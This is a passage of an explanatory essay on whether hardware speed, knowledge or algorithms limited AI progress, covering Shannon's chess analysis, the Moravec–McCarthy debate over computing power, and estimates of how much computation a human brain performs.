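# Hardware, Knowledge or Algorithms: What Explains the Gap Between Machine and Human Cognition

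## What does it mean to say that hardware, knowledge or algorithms is the missing ingredient?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as understanding language, recognising objects, planning and playing games. The field began in the 1950s, and for most of its history machines fell far short of people at most of these tasks. Researchers offered three explanations: computers were too slow, programs contained too little knowledge about the world, or nobody had found the right methods, or algorithms. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for intelligence, while John McCarthy, who named the field, thought they were fast enough but that the ideas were missing.

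Which ingredient people think is missing affects what they work on. A research director who blames hardware buys faster machines or waits for them, while one who blames missing knowledge hires people to write facts down. But the explanations overlap, because each ingredient can partly replace the others. People who call one of them "missing" may also mean quite different things by it.

### The three ingredients

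Hardware is the physical machine, and in this dispute the word mainly refers to the machine's speed. Suppose a car's navigation app finds the best route but takes ten minutes to do it, by which time the driver has already passed the junction. A faster chip would fix the problem.

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine does. Engineers count it in operations, and the usual unit for modern AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed rather than total compute. Older writings give speed in MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second.

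Running compute is the calculation needed to use a system, for instance to answer one question. Training compute is the calculation needed to create a system that learns from examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A single machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need over 3,000 years for that, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which run for weeks or months.

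Most early programs needed no training compute, because programmers wrote them by hand. Someone who called computers too slow in 1970 usually meant too slow to run a program. Today, a developer's machine can be fast enough to run a system but far too slow to train it.

Knowledge is information about the subject at hand. The navigation app lacks knowledge if its map leaves out a bridge that opened last month, and a faster chip won't help it route drivers across that bridge. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, defined knowledge more carefully in *The Knowledge Level* (1981) as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent to predict, from the agent's goals, what it will do. People often reason this way, as when they say a man "knows about cars" and expect him to fix one, with no idea how his brain stores the information.

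An algorithm is the step-by-step method a program follows, including any method it uses to learn. A navigation app with a poor algorithm might measure every possible sequence of streets from start to finish. With the same map and chip, a better algorithm abandons a partial route as soon as it is longer than a complete route already found.

Knowledge and algorithms overlap. In 1958 Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a chess program. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that it combined step-by-step procedures for finding moves with heuristics, rules of thumb from ordinary chess strategy that reduced the number of moves to explore. Such a rule is both chess knowledge and part of the program's method. Newell accepted this overlap. He held that knowledge requires both stored symbols and a process that uses them, because the symbols do nothing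 on their own. A workable convention is to count whatever is specific to a subject as knowledge, and whatever would carry over unchanged to another subject as algorithm.

### A test for a bottleneck

An ingredient is the bottleneck if more of it closes the gap while the other two stay the same. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out several simple cases in chess before any computer could play it. The simplest program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists the legal moves and picks one at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and could generally give checkmate in four or five moves. Hardware is not this program's bottleneck, because on a computer a million times faster it would still choose moves at random and lose in just as few.

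Another of Shannon's programs looks ahead to a fixed depth, trying each of its own moves, then each reply, and so on. It scores the resulting positions with a formula that gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always makes the best reply. Trying many steps and comparing where they lead is called search.

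More speed helps here, but only gradually. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly a thousand possibilities after one move by each side and about a billion after three moves each. At a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move. A computer a thousand times faster could answer in a second, or spend the same 16 minutes looking one move further for each side.

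Chess masters consider far fewer positions than the machine does. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a master who thought aloud while choosing a move considered 44 positions in all. Shannon attributed this to the hundreds or thousands of standard situations that a master has learned to recognise, which direct attention to the few lines worth following.

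So knowledge looks like the bottleneck for this program, but that conclusion depends on how large an increase in speed or knowledge we consider. With unlimited speed, the same program would play perfectly, because chess must end after a finite number of moves. Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ variations for a whole game, which would take over 10⁹⁰ years at one per microsecond. With unlimited knowledge, the program would also play perfectly, because it could look up the right move for each of roughly 10⁴³ positions in a dictionary without searching.

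In Nim, where players take turns removing matches from piles, an algorithm makes both powerful hardware and extensive knowledge unnecessary. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, as with piles of 3, 5 and 6, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Westinghouse engineers exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly at the New York World's Fair, before general-purpose electronic computers existed. No comparable formula is known for chess.

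Any of the three can therefore pass the test if we allow it to increase without limit. Calling one of them the bottleneck is informative only if we specify a task, a starting point and a plausible range of improvement.

"Computers are too slow" can also mean three different things: that the machine is slower than the task requires, given how the program works; that a faster machine would do the task with nothing else changed; or that more speed is the quickest or cheapest way to get the task done. For perfect chess in 1950, the first claim was true, the second was true in principle, and the third was false, because relying on faster hardware was hopeless. Shannon recommended selecting moves better, remarking that "a little selection goes a long way".

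Conversely, adding speed may be the quickest way to improve a program even when its worst defect is ignorance, if chips become cheaper every year and experts' time does not. Something like this happened in chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular kind until the 1970s, when programs that examined everything became stronger, thanks to more processing power and more efficient search methods. This is evidence against the claim that selection was the quickest route, but not against the claim that the programs lacked a master's knowledge. Because speed and search methods improved together, it also does not show that speed alone was enough.

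### How one ingredient can stand in for another

A small calculation shows how knowledge can substitute for computer speed. In a game where each player has 30 possible moves per turn, a program that searches every move for 4 turns, counting each player's move as one turn, examines 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines of play. A second program that uses knowledge of the game to select 6 moves at each turn examines 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296. If those 6 always include the best move, both programs reach the same decision, but at this depth the first needs a computer 625 times faster to reach it in the same time.

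A better algorithm can do similar work without any knowledge of which moves are good in general. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already examined. In the best case, where the program tries the strongest move first every time, the 4-step search needs only 1,799 lines instead of 810,000, about 450 times fewer, and gives the same answer as the full search. Good guesses about which move to try first bring the number of lines closer to that best case, so knowledge and algorithm help each other here.

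Speed, however, is a poor substitute for selectivity. Each further step multiplies the first program's work by 30, so looking two steps further multiplies it by 900. A computer 625 times faster therefore lets it search only one more complete step. The same two steps multiply the selective program's work by only 36, and the difference between the programs widens with depth.

| Steps ahead | Lines with 30 moves per step | Lines with 6 moves per step | Speed that the knowledge is worth |
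|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 36 | 25 times |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,296 | 625 times |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | 46,656 | 15,625 times |
| 8 | 656,100,000,000 | 1,679,616 | 390,625 times |

The amount of computation that a piece of knowledge saves depends on the depth of the search, so knowledge that is only a convenience in a shallow search is close to indispensable in a deep one.

The table also shows that the bottleneck test can fail to identify a missing ingredient. Suppose that playing as well as a person requires looking 8 steps ahead, and that the computer has time for 810,000 lines. Making the computer three times faster leaves the unselective program at 4 steps. Adding the knowledge without the extra speed brings it to 7, and adding both brings it to 8. The program needs both ingredients, so two researchers who each added only one could both correctly report that their remedy had failed.

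The example overstates the value of knowledge in one respect, because it assumes that the program picks the right 6 moves. A program that discards the best move at the first step will never find it, however fast it runs. A full search avoids this mistake within its depth, although it wastes computation on bad moves. Shannon warned that the screening should not throw out moves that only look bad, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture, because these are often very strong.

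A slow machine and an ignorant one can even look the same from outside. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a machine that has the rules has, in a sense, all the information it needs. Newell defined an agent's knowledge to include everything that follows from what it has been told. He granted that this is a poor approximation when the agent has little time to work out the consequences, as when a person has just met a new set of mathematical axioms. A machine that hasn't had time to work them out will behave as if it did not know them, and an observer may recommend giving it more facts when more calculation would have helped.

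### From stored knowledge to training data

Shannon thought the chess machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so the only way to improve its play was to improve the program. Most modern systems work differently. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, a program passes examples through layers of simple connected units, and after each error the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. In an image-recognition system, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. The developers supply pictures rather than a description of a face, and the system's knowledge of faces comes from those pictures.

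Knowledge now enters mainly as training data, and the names of the three ingredients have changed to match. Bengio and colleagues list the inputs to progress as compute, algorithmic advances and data. Their "data" includes internet text, images and other training material, and its quality matters as well as its quantity. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, had named the same three as the fundamental factors in modern machine learning.

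Data is different from knowledge, though. How much a system learns from its data depends on the training algorithm and the available compute. People used to put knowledge into systems by hand, but now it is partly a product of data, algorithms and compute. A model that knows too little may need more text, or a longer training run on the text it already has.

Compute can also produce data, since developers now train systems partly on synthetic data, which other programs have generated. But systems still get some knowledge from people, who demonstrate tasks and rate answers during training, and from databases or the web, which a finished system may search.

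Because better algorithms let each operation achieve more, some researchers combine compute and algorithms into a single number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses a measure called effective compute, in which an operation counts for more as algorithms improve. One unit of compute today may do what took two or more units a year earlier. Like the chess calculation, this converts a better method into an equivalent gain in speed. The measure is convenient for forecasting, but it treats compute and algorithms as interchangeable, which the table above gives some reason to doubt, at least over large changes of scale.

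The bottleneck test also applies to learning systems, and one well-known case nearly meets its conditions. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind most leading AI models today. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, the data and compute available to them were about the same as before. The improvement therefore came largely from the algorithm.

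Most comparisons are harder to interpret because more than one ingredient may have changed. Bengio and colleagues offer OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of efficiency, since it probably took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5 and scores higher on a range of tests. But the two models may have learned from different data, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the algorithm. By their figures, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about two and a half times, while algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. A new model that beats an old one has usually had more compute, more data and better algorithms, so measuring what each contributed takes experiments that change one at a time.

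## Were the computers of the 1970s already fast enough?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated what a machine would need to pass for a person in conversation. He proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

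Estimates of the brain's storage ranged at the time from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing leaned towards the lower end and thought that most of it held visual memories. He said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. That is about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but some 6,000 times what the computer at Manchester could hold.

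He thought computers probably didn't need to be faster. Their electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety. But that advantage does not make up for the fact that the brain's billions of cells all work at once, while a computer of that period did roughly one thing at a time.

Turing thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to about a billion digits, which matches his storage estimate. The total covers the machine's knowledge as well as its methods, since people would have to write both by hand. As a quicker alternative, Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it.

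In a BBC talk the next year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing again said that existing computers might well be fast enough, though they probably had too little storage. He compared making them think to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took much the same view in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the meeting that launched the field. They granted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that people could not write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

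### Moravec's case for raw power

Turing had set vision aside by specifying a blind opponent, but vision later persuaded Hans Moravec that computers were too slow. In the 1970s Moravec was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, where he wrote programs to steer a vehicle by television camera. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's large shared computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow even for simple stereo vision in real time. The orthodox view in AI was that existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly said would require two Newtons and three Einsteins.

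In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued the opposite, starting with animals. Octopuses and squid have large brains and eyes that evolved separately from those of vertebrates. He described a filmed octopus that tried repeatedly to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, then wrapped three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. Birds, whose last common ancestor with people lived 300 million years ago, beat most mammals at some learning tasks, using parts of the brain that mammals lack. Moravec argued that since evolution had produced intelligence several times, it might be easier to build than people assumed.

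This is reasonable evidence that perception and simple problem-solving do not depend on one lucky design. It is weaker evidence about language or mathematics, since Moravec noted that no other species had developed a culture comparable to ours.

Moravec next drew an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. He argued that an aircraft is extremely hard to design without enough power for its weight, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered machines, but that even a roof shingle will fly if it has enough power. Engineers refined the theory of lift and turbulence most effectively after they had some experience with poor aeroplanes.

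The analogy works only if a crude design performs better with more power. Some AI programs do, but others, like Shannon's random chess player, don't. Moravec responded by asserting that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning methods that would work through sheer quantity of calculation if machines could run them. In the meantime, he wrote, researchers were spending their effort looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist.

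He also expected faster machines to lead to better methods. Researchers could run competing schemes that were then impractical and compare the results, which would suggest new ideas. Programs could take over more of the writing of efficient code. The early systems would be clumsy, but they would help people build better ones.

Moravec concluded that the PDP-10 was about a million times too weak to match the human brain, based on rough comparisons with the visual system and the brain's number of nerve cells. He thought the gap could close in about ten years. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected the new market for microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. After a thousandfold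 fall in price, it would buy the equivalent of a million of them, which would bring hardware parity, the point at which a computer can do as much useful calculation per second as a human brain.

Few of Moravec's colleagues worried about this large shortage of computing power. He blamed wishful thinking, a fear that AI would lose its funding if it looked impractical, and snobbery. He wrote that influential researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which the essential task is to discover laws. He thought it was closer to rocketry, where people learn by building things and improving them. His account of their motives is only an impression, but the difference between the two views affects how useful fast machines are. If intelligence rests on a few deep principles, fast machines are of limited use until somebody finds them, but if it comes from many small improvements, they speed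 up the search for each one.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, replied within three weeks and doubted the essay's conclusions in general. He wrote that there was no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence, though he said only "perhaps" about human-level vision, the subject Moravec knew best.

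He then granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

McCarthy was also sceptical of the biology. He rejected the idea that neural networks must be a good design because animals have them, since a designer can build things that evolution cannot produce, though he added that he might have misunderstood the point. He wanted evidence that squid use their light displays to communicate, and found the speculation about intelligent conflict between squid and sperm whales "far out". He thought that modern humans were probably the most intelligent individual animals, which Moravec had doubted. He also remarked that organisms had apparently been very simple for most of the two billion years of evolution. If anything, that helps Moravec's case, because it leaves less time for intelligence to evolve. McCarthy did not answer the argument from octopuses and birds in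 these comments.

McCarthy's reply on brute force was stronger. He called the claim that brute-force solutions were known "simply false" and proposed that anyone who knew one for vision demonstrate it on a single picture. By Moravec's figures, one simple operation on a picture of a million points, such as subtracting the local average brightness, took the PDP-10 at least 160 seconds. The human visual system applied about a thousand such operations to each image. One picture would therefore take about 44 hours on the PDP-10, or just under nine on the newer KL-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

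This is a good argument against calling the solutions "known". A slow computer delays a method that works but doesn't stop anyone from running it once. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a popular version of the essay, nevertheless repeated the sentence about known solutions unchanged.

The same version gives a better reason for wanting speed. Moravec's program for steering the vehicle needed several minutes for each camera frame, and he often had to process tens of frames to see whether a change had helped, which took hours. He could not reasonably try some promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. McCarthy's test would have the same problem. If someone needed a hundred runs to get the 44-hour program right, the runs would take six months, or five weeks even on the KL-10. So the test could expose a false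 claim to have a solution, but it is little help in estimating how much faster people would find one with better machines.

McCarthy also objected to Moravec's estimate of how much of the brain's work a program could skip. Moravec had cut his estimate for vision from 1.6 million PDP-10s to 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. McCarthy "demanded" a reduction of more than this factor of 16. This is the same dispute as the one over selective search in chess. If a program could skip all but a thousandth of the original work, the estimate would fall from 100,000 PDP-10s to 1,600.

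### How far the two men disagreed

Most of McCarthy's points are compatible with Moravec's. Moravec called computing power an essential ingredient, so he allowed for others, and he expected experiments on faster machines to produce new methods. He could accept that the ideas of 1976 might fail even with a billion times more power. McCarthy's concession about the shortest path is close to what Moravec recommended.

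McCarthy and Moravec contradicted each other about brute-force solutions, and McCarthy had the better argument on that point. They also had different expectations about whether existing machines could ever be fast enough, but neither had proof. McCarthy believed people could find programs efficient enough for the computers of 1976. Moravec saw no evidence that such programs existed for many problems, and thought looking for them was a slow way to make progress.

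McCarthy's belief is hard to test, because failing to find an efficient program doesn't show that none exists. He also set no useful deadline. In his interview notes *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he wrote that AI still had conceptual problems that nobody had formulated, and that human-level programs might take between 5 and 500 years. He pointed out that it took a hundred years to get from Mendel's work on heredity to the genetic code.

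McCarthy (2007) set out all three diagnoses in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for general readers. He wrote that a few people thought AI could reach human level through large numbers of programs of the existing kind and vast knowledge bases, stores of facts written so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Most researchers believed it needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would happen. Some thought it needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. McCarthy himself thought the computers of thirty years earlier, which he and Moravec had argued about, had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

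In a set of undated slides, McCarthy said that human-level AI would not come from another thousandfold increase in computer speed, from adding more facts of the same kind to Cyc (a large hand-written collection of common sense), or from bigger neural networks.

The 2007 introduction also contains a rule for interpreting results. Whenever people outperform computers, or computers need a great deal of calculation to match people, McCarthy concluded that the programmers did not understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. He applied the rule to chess programs even after they had beaten the world champion. The rule is reasonable as a claim about efficiency, but it counts both a failure on a slow machine and a success on a fast one as evidence of missing ideas, so we can't use it to judge whether faster machines were the quicker route.

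### Why nobody settled it

Giving AI researchers much faster computers in the late 1970s could have tested Moravec's view, but by his account they did not get them. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the computers used in AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Computing got much cheaper in those decades, but the money available for each machine fell just as fast, so researchers bought more computers rather than more powerful ones.

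| Period | Rough price of a computer used in AI research | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

Nuclear weapons laboratories, by contrast, repeatedly upgraded to new supercomputers, as Moravec (2000) points out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

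The history of McCarthy's laboratory broadly fits this account. SAILDART (2020), an archive of the laboratory's files, dates the lab's first large computer to 1966, its KA-10 (the PDP-10 model in Moravec's calculations) to 1968 and its KL-10 to 1976. According to Stanford News Service's *'Retirement party' for 25-year-old computer*, the system stayed in service until June 1991. By McCarthy's figures, the KL-10 was about five times faster than the KA-10, so "1 MIPS" is only approximate. But Moravec estimated that sharing the machine left each user about a tenth of its power, and a fivefold gain is tiny compared with the millionfold gain he wanted.

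In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why the stall in computer speed should have held back the whole field. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, funders could have sped it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the best computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the best computer had stayed slow too.

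Moravec replied that AI had stalled mainly because it could never afford a supercomputer, and only in small part because generations of students had absorbed McCarthy's belief that nobody needed one. Cheap special-purpose machines had not solved the problem either. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk gave him 20. Hanson's scheme of concentrating all the equipment in one per cent of the laboratories would have given those laboratories a hundred times more computing power. Moravec estimated that this was worth about a seven-year lead, but he thought the political fallout would have lost the field most of its funding.

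Moravec then applied a simple model to Hanson's scheme. If a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, ten researchers who spent the same budget on supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He also agreed that if a few researchers suddenly got enormous power, other bottlenecks would appear. So even the strongest advocate of the hardware explanation thought that finding the right methods took a great deal of human work. He claimed that computer power limited the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

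Hanson also objected to Moravec's evidence, which was that results in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved with faster machines. He said that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed, and had chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge. Progress in the fields they avoided does not show that speed was holding back work on the problems they chose. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, which concedes part of the argument that programs lacked knowledge.

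Researchers' choice of field also helps explain why both sides felt sure. Early computers could do as much arithmetic as thousands of clerks, and by the 1970s programs for reasoning and games performed at modest human levels. Moravec later wrote that people working on such programs could defensibly think they lacked only the right program. In vision, however, one image could fill a computer's memory and serious analysis of it took hours, while human eyes and brains did far more several times a second.

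More money would not have settled the question in 1976. Moravec estimated that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the KA-10, which still left them short of his target by a factor of about 10,000. Researchers could have used them to test whether vision research moved faster with better equipment, but not to find out what a millionfold increase in speed would do.

The long stall was a better test of McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s needed only better programs, because researchers spent thirty years trying new ideas on machines of roughly constant speed. They made progress in reasoning and games, but their robots improved little and nobody came close to a program with human-level intelligence. That counts somewhat against McCarthy's view, but it isn't decisive, because he had allowed that success could take up to 500 years.

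## How much computing does a human brain do?

Moravec's claim that AI needed a million times more computing power depended on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Researchers cannot measure this directly, because a brain does not work by adding and multiplying decimal numbers. They estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does, given the right software.

The most thorough review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He compared four methods: scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, adding up the work of the brain's cells, using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and comparing how fast brains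 and computers move information.

The brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. Axons meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

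### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec's best-known estimate, in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs already did similar work. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image. At about ten images a second, that makes 10 million detections a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second (1,000 MIPS) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second (100 million MIPS) for the whole brain.

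This works out at only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) also cites the speed of the chess computer Deep Blue as support for the figure.

The factor of 100,000 is uncertain. Moravec put the weight of a retina at 0.02 grams, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times heavier. Size may not be the right basis for comparison anyway. Carlsmith tried several others, keeping Moravec's figure of 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina:

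| Basis of comparison | Brain relative to retina | Calculations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written widely on simulating brains, told Moravec that he should count neurons, because the brain and retina are built differently. By Moravec's figures, the brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, and using that ratio would cut his estimate a hundredfold. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can replace a few large neurons with many small ones that together use the same amount of energy and materials.

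The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to enormous changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Some recent neural networks predict the spikes the retina sends to the brain, and they need 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each fibre, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1,000. Scaling these figures up in the same ways gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

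Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, because the networks were early attempts and nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. One of them uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 points. EfficientNet-B2 identifies the main object in a picture about as accurately as a person on a standard test. It uses only half as much computation to process ten colour images a second, each roughly 224 by 224 points.

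The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while neurons elsewhere form many loops. Either difference could mean that a piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does more computing than an equal-sized piece of retina. Moravec suspected the opposite, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have given the retina more computing power than average. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to estimating the whole brain's computing by scaling up from the retina.

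Another estimate starts from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumed that a network as reliable as human vision would need 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also assumed that recognising pictures uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity. Dividing 10¹² by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He admitted that the inputs were largely made up, and compared the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

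The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in 2019. He compared a speech-recognition system that used 10⁹ FLOP/s with at least 0.1% of the brain, which implied no more than 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. He compared a translation system that used 10¹¹ FLOP/s with 1% of the brain, which implied 10¹³. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. These estimates assume that the systems match human abilities, but a system that transcribes speech well may do only part of what a listener's brain does with the speech.

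### Counting neurons and synapses

In 1976 Moravec had also tried counting the brain's parts. He measured computing power by how much new information a machine's changes of state could produce in a second. He treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can turn on or off every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 computer ran one instruction every microsecond. It took 27 bits to specify one of 32 instructions, one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations, so the computer's maximum was 27 million bits a second. The brain's figure is about 1.5 million times larger, which is the gap he described in his essay.

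Real neurons fire far less often than they could. Each spike uses energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. By Moravec's formula, a neuron that fires at random about once a second produces about 11 bits a second instead of 1,000. But Moravec's count left out the work of combining signals at thousands of synapses per neuron.

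Later estimates counted synapses and multiplied by how often spikes arrive. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle took 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 impulses a second and got 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, for about 10¹⁷. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁴ connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, for 2 × 10¹⁶. Carlsmith points out that such estimates differ mainly in the numbers they plug in. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because a flaw in the shared method would affect them all.

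Carlsmith thinks earlier estimates assumed firing rates that were too high. With one spike a second instead of 100, Bostrom's figure would fall to about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. The simplest model needs one FLOP per arriving spike, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. His higher figure is 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 for the way a signal rises and fades over time and leaves room for other complications. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

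A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a computer may have to update every neuron many times between spikes. Three common models, applied to 10¹¹ neurons, have very different costs:

| Model of a neuron | Calculation per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
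| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thought that the Hodgkin–Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary. He found the computation used for learning among the hardest to estimate, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. Most of the learning rules he looked at would add between 1 and 100 FLOP per arriving spike, about the same as signalling. He expected other processes, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells and the activity of the brain's non-neuronal cells, to add little computation. Most of these processes are slower than spikes or affect whole groups of cells at once, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much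 energy as a neuron.

The total therefore stays at about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This range depends heavily on the assumption that a computer only has to update a synapse when a spike arrives. If it had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

### Energy and communication

Merkle also used the brain's energy budget to count its operations. He estimated how much energy it takes to send a spike a given distance and how many synapses the spike passes on the way. This gave about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, a fifth of his direct count.

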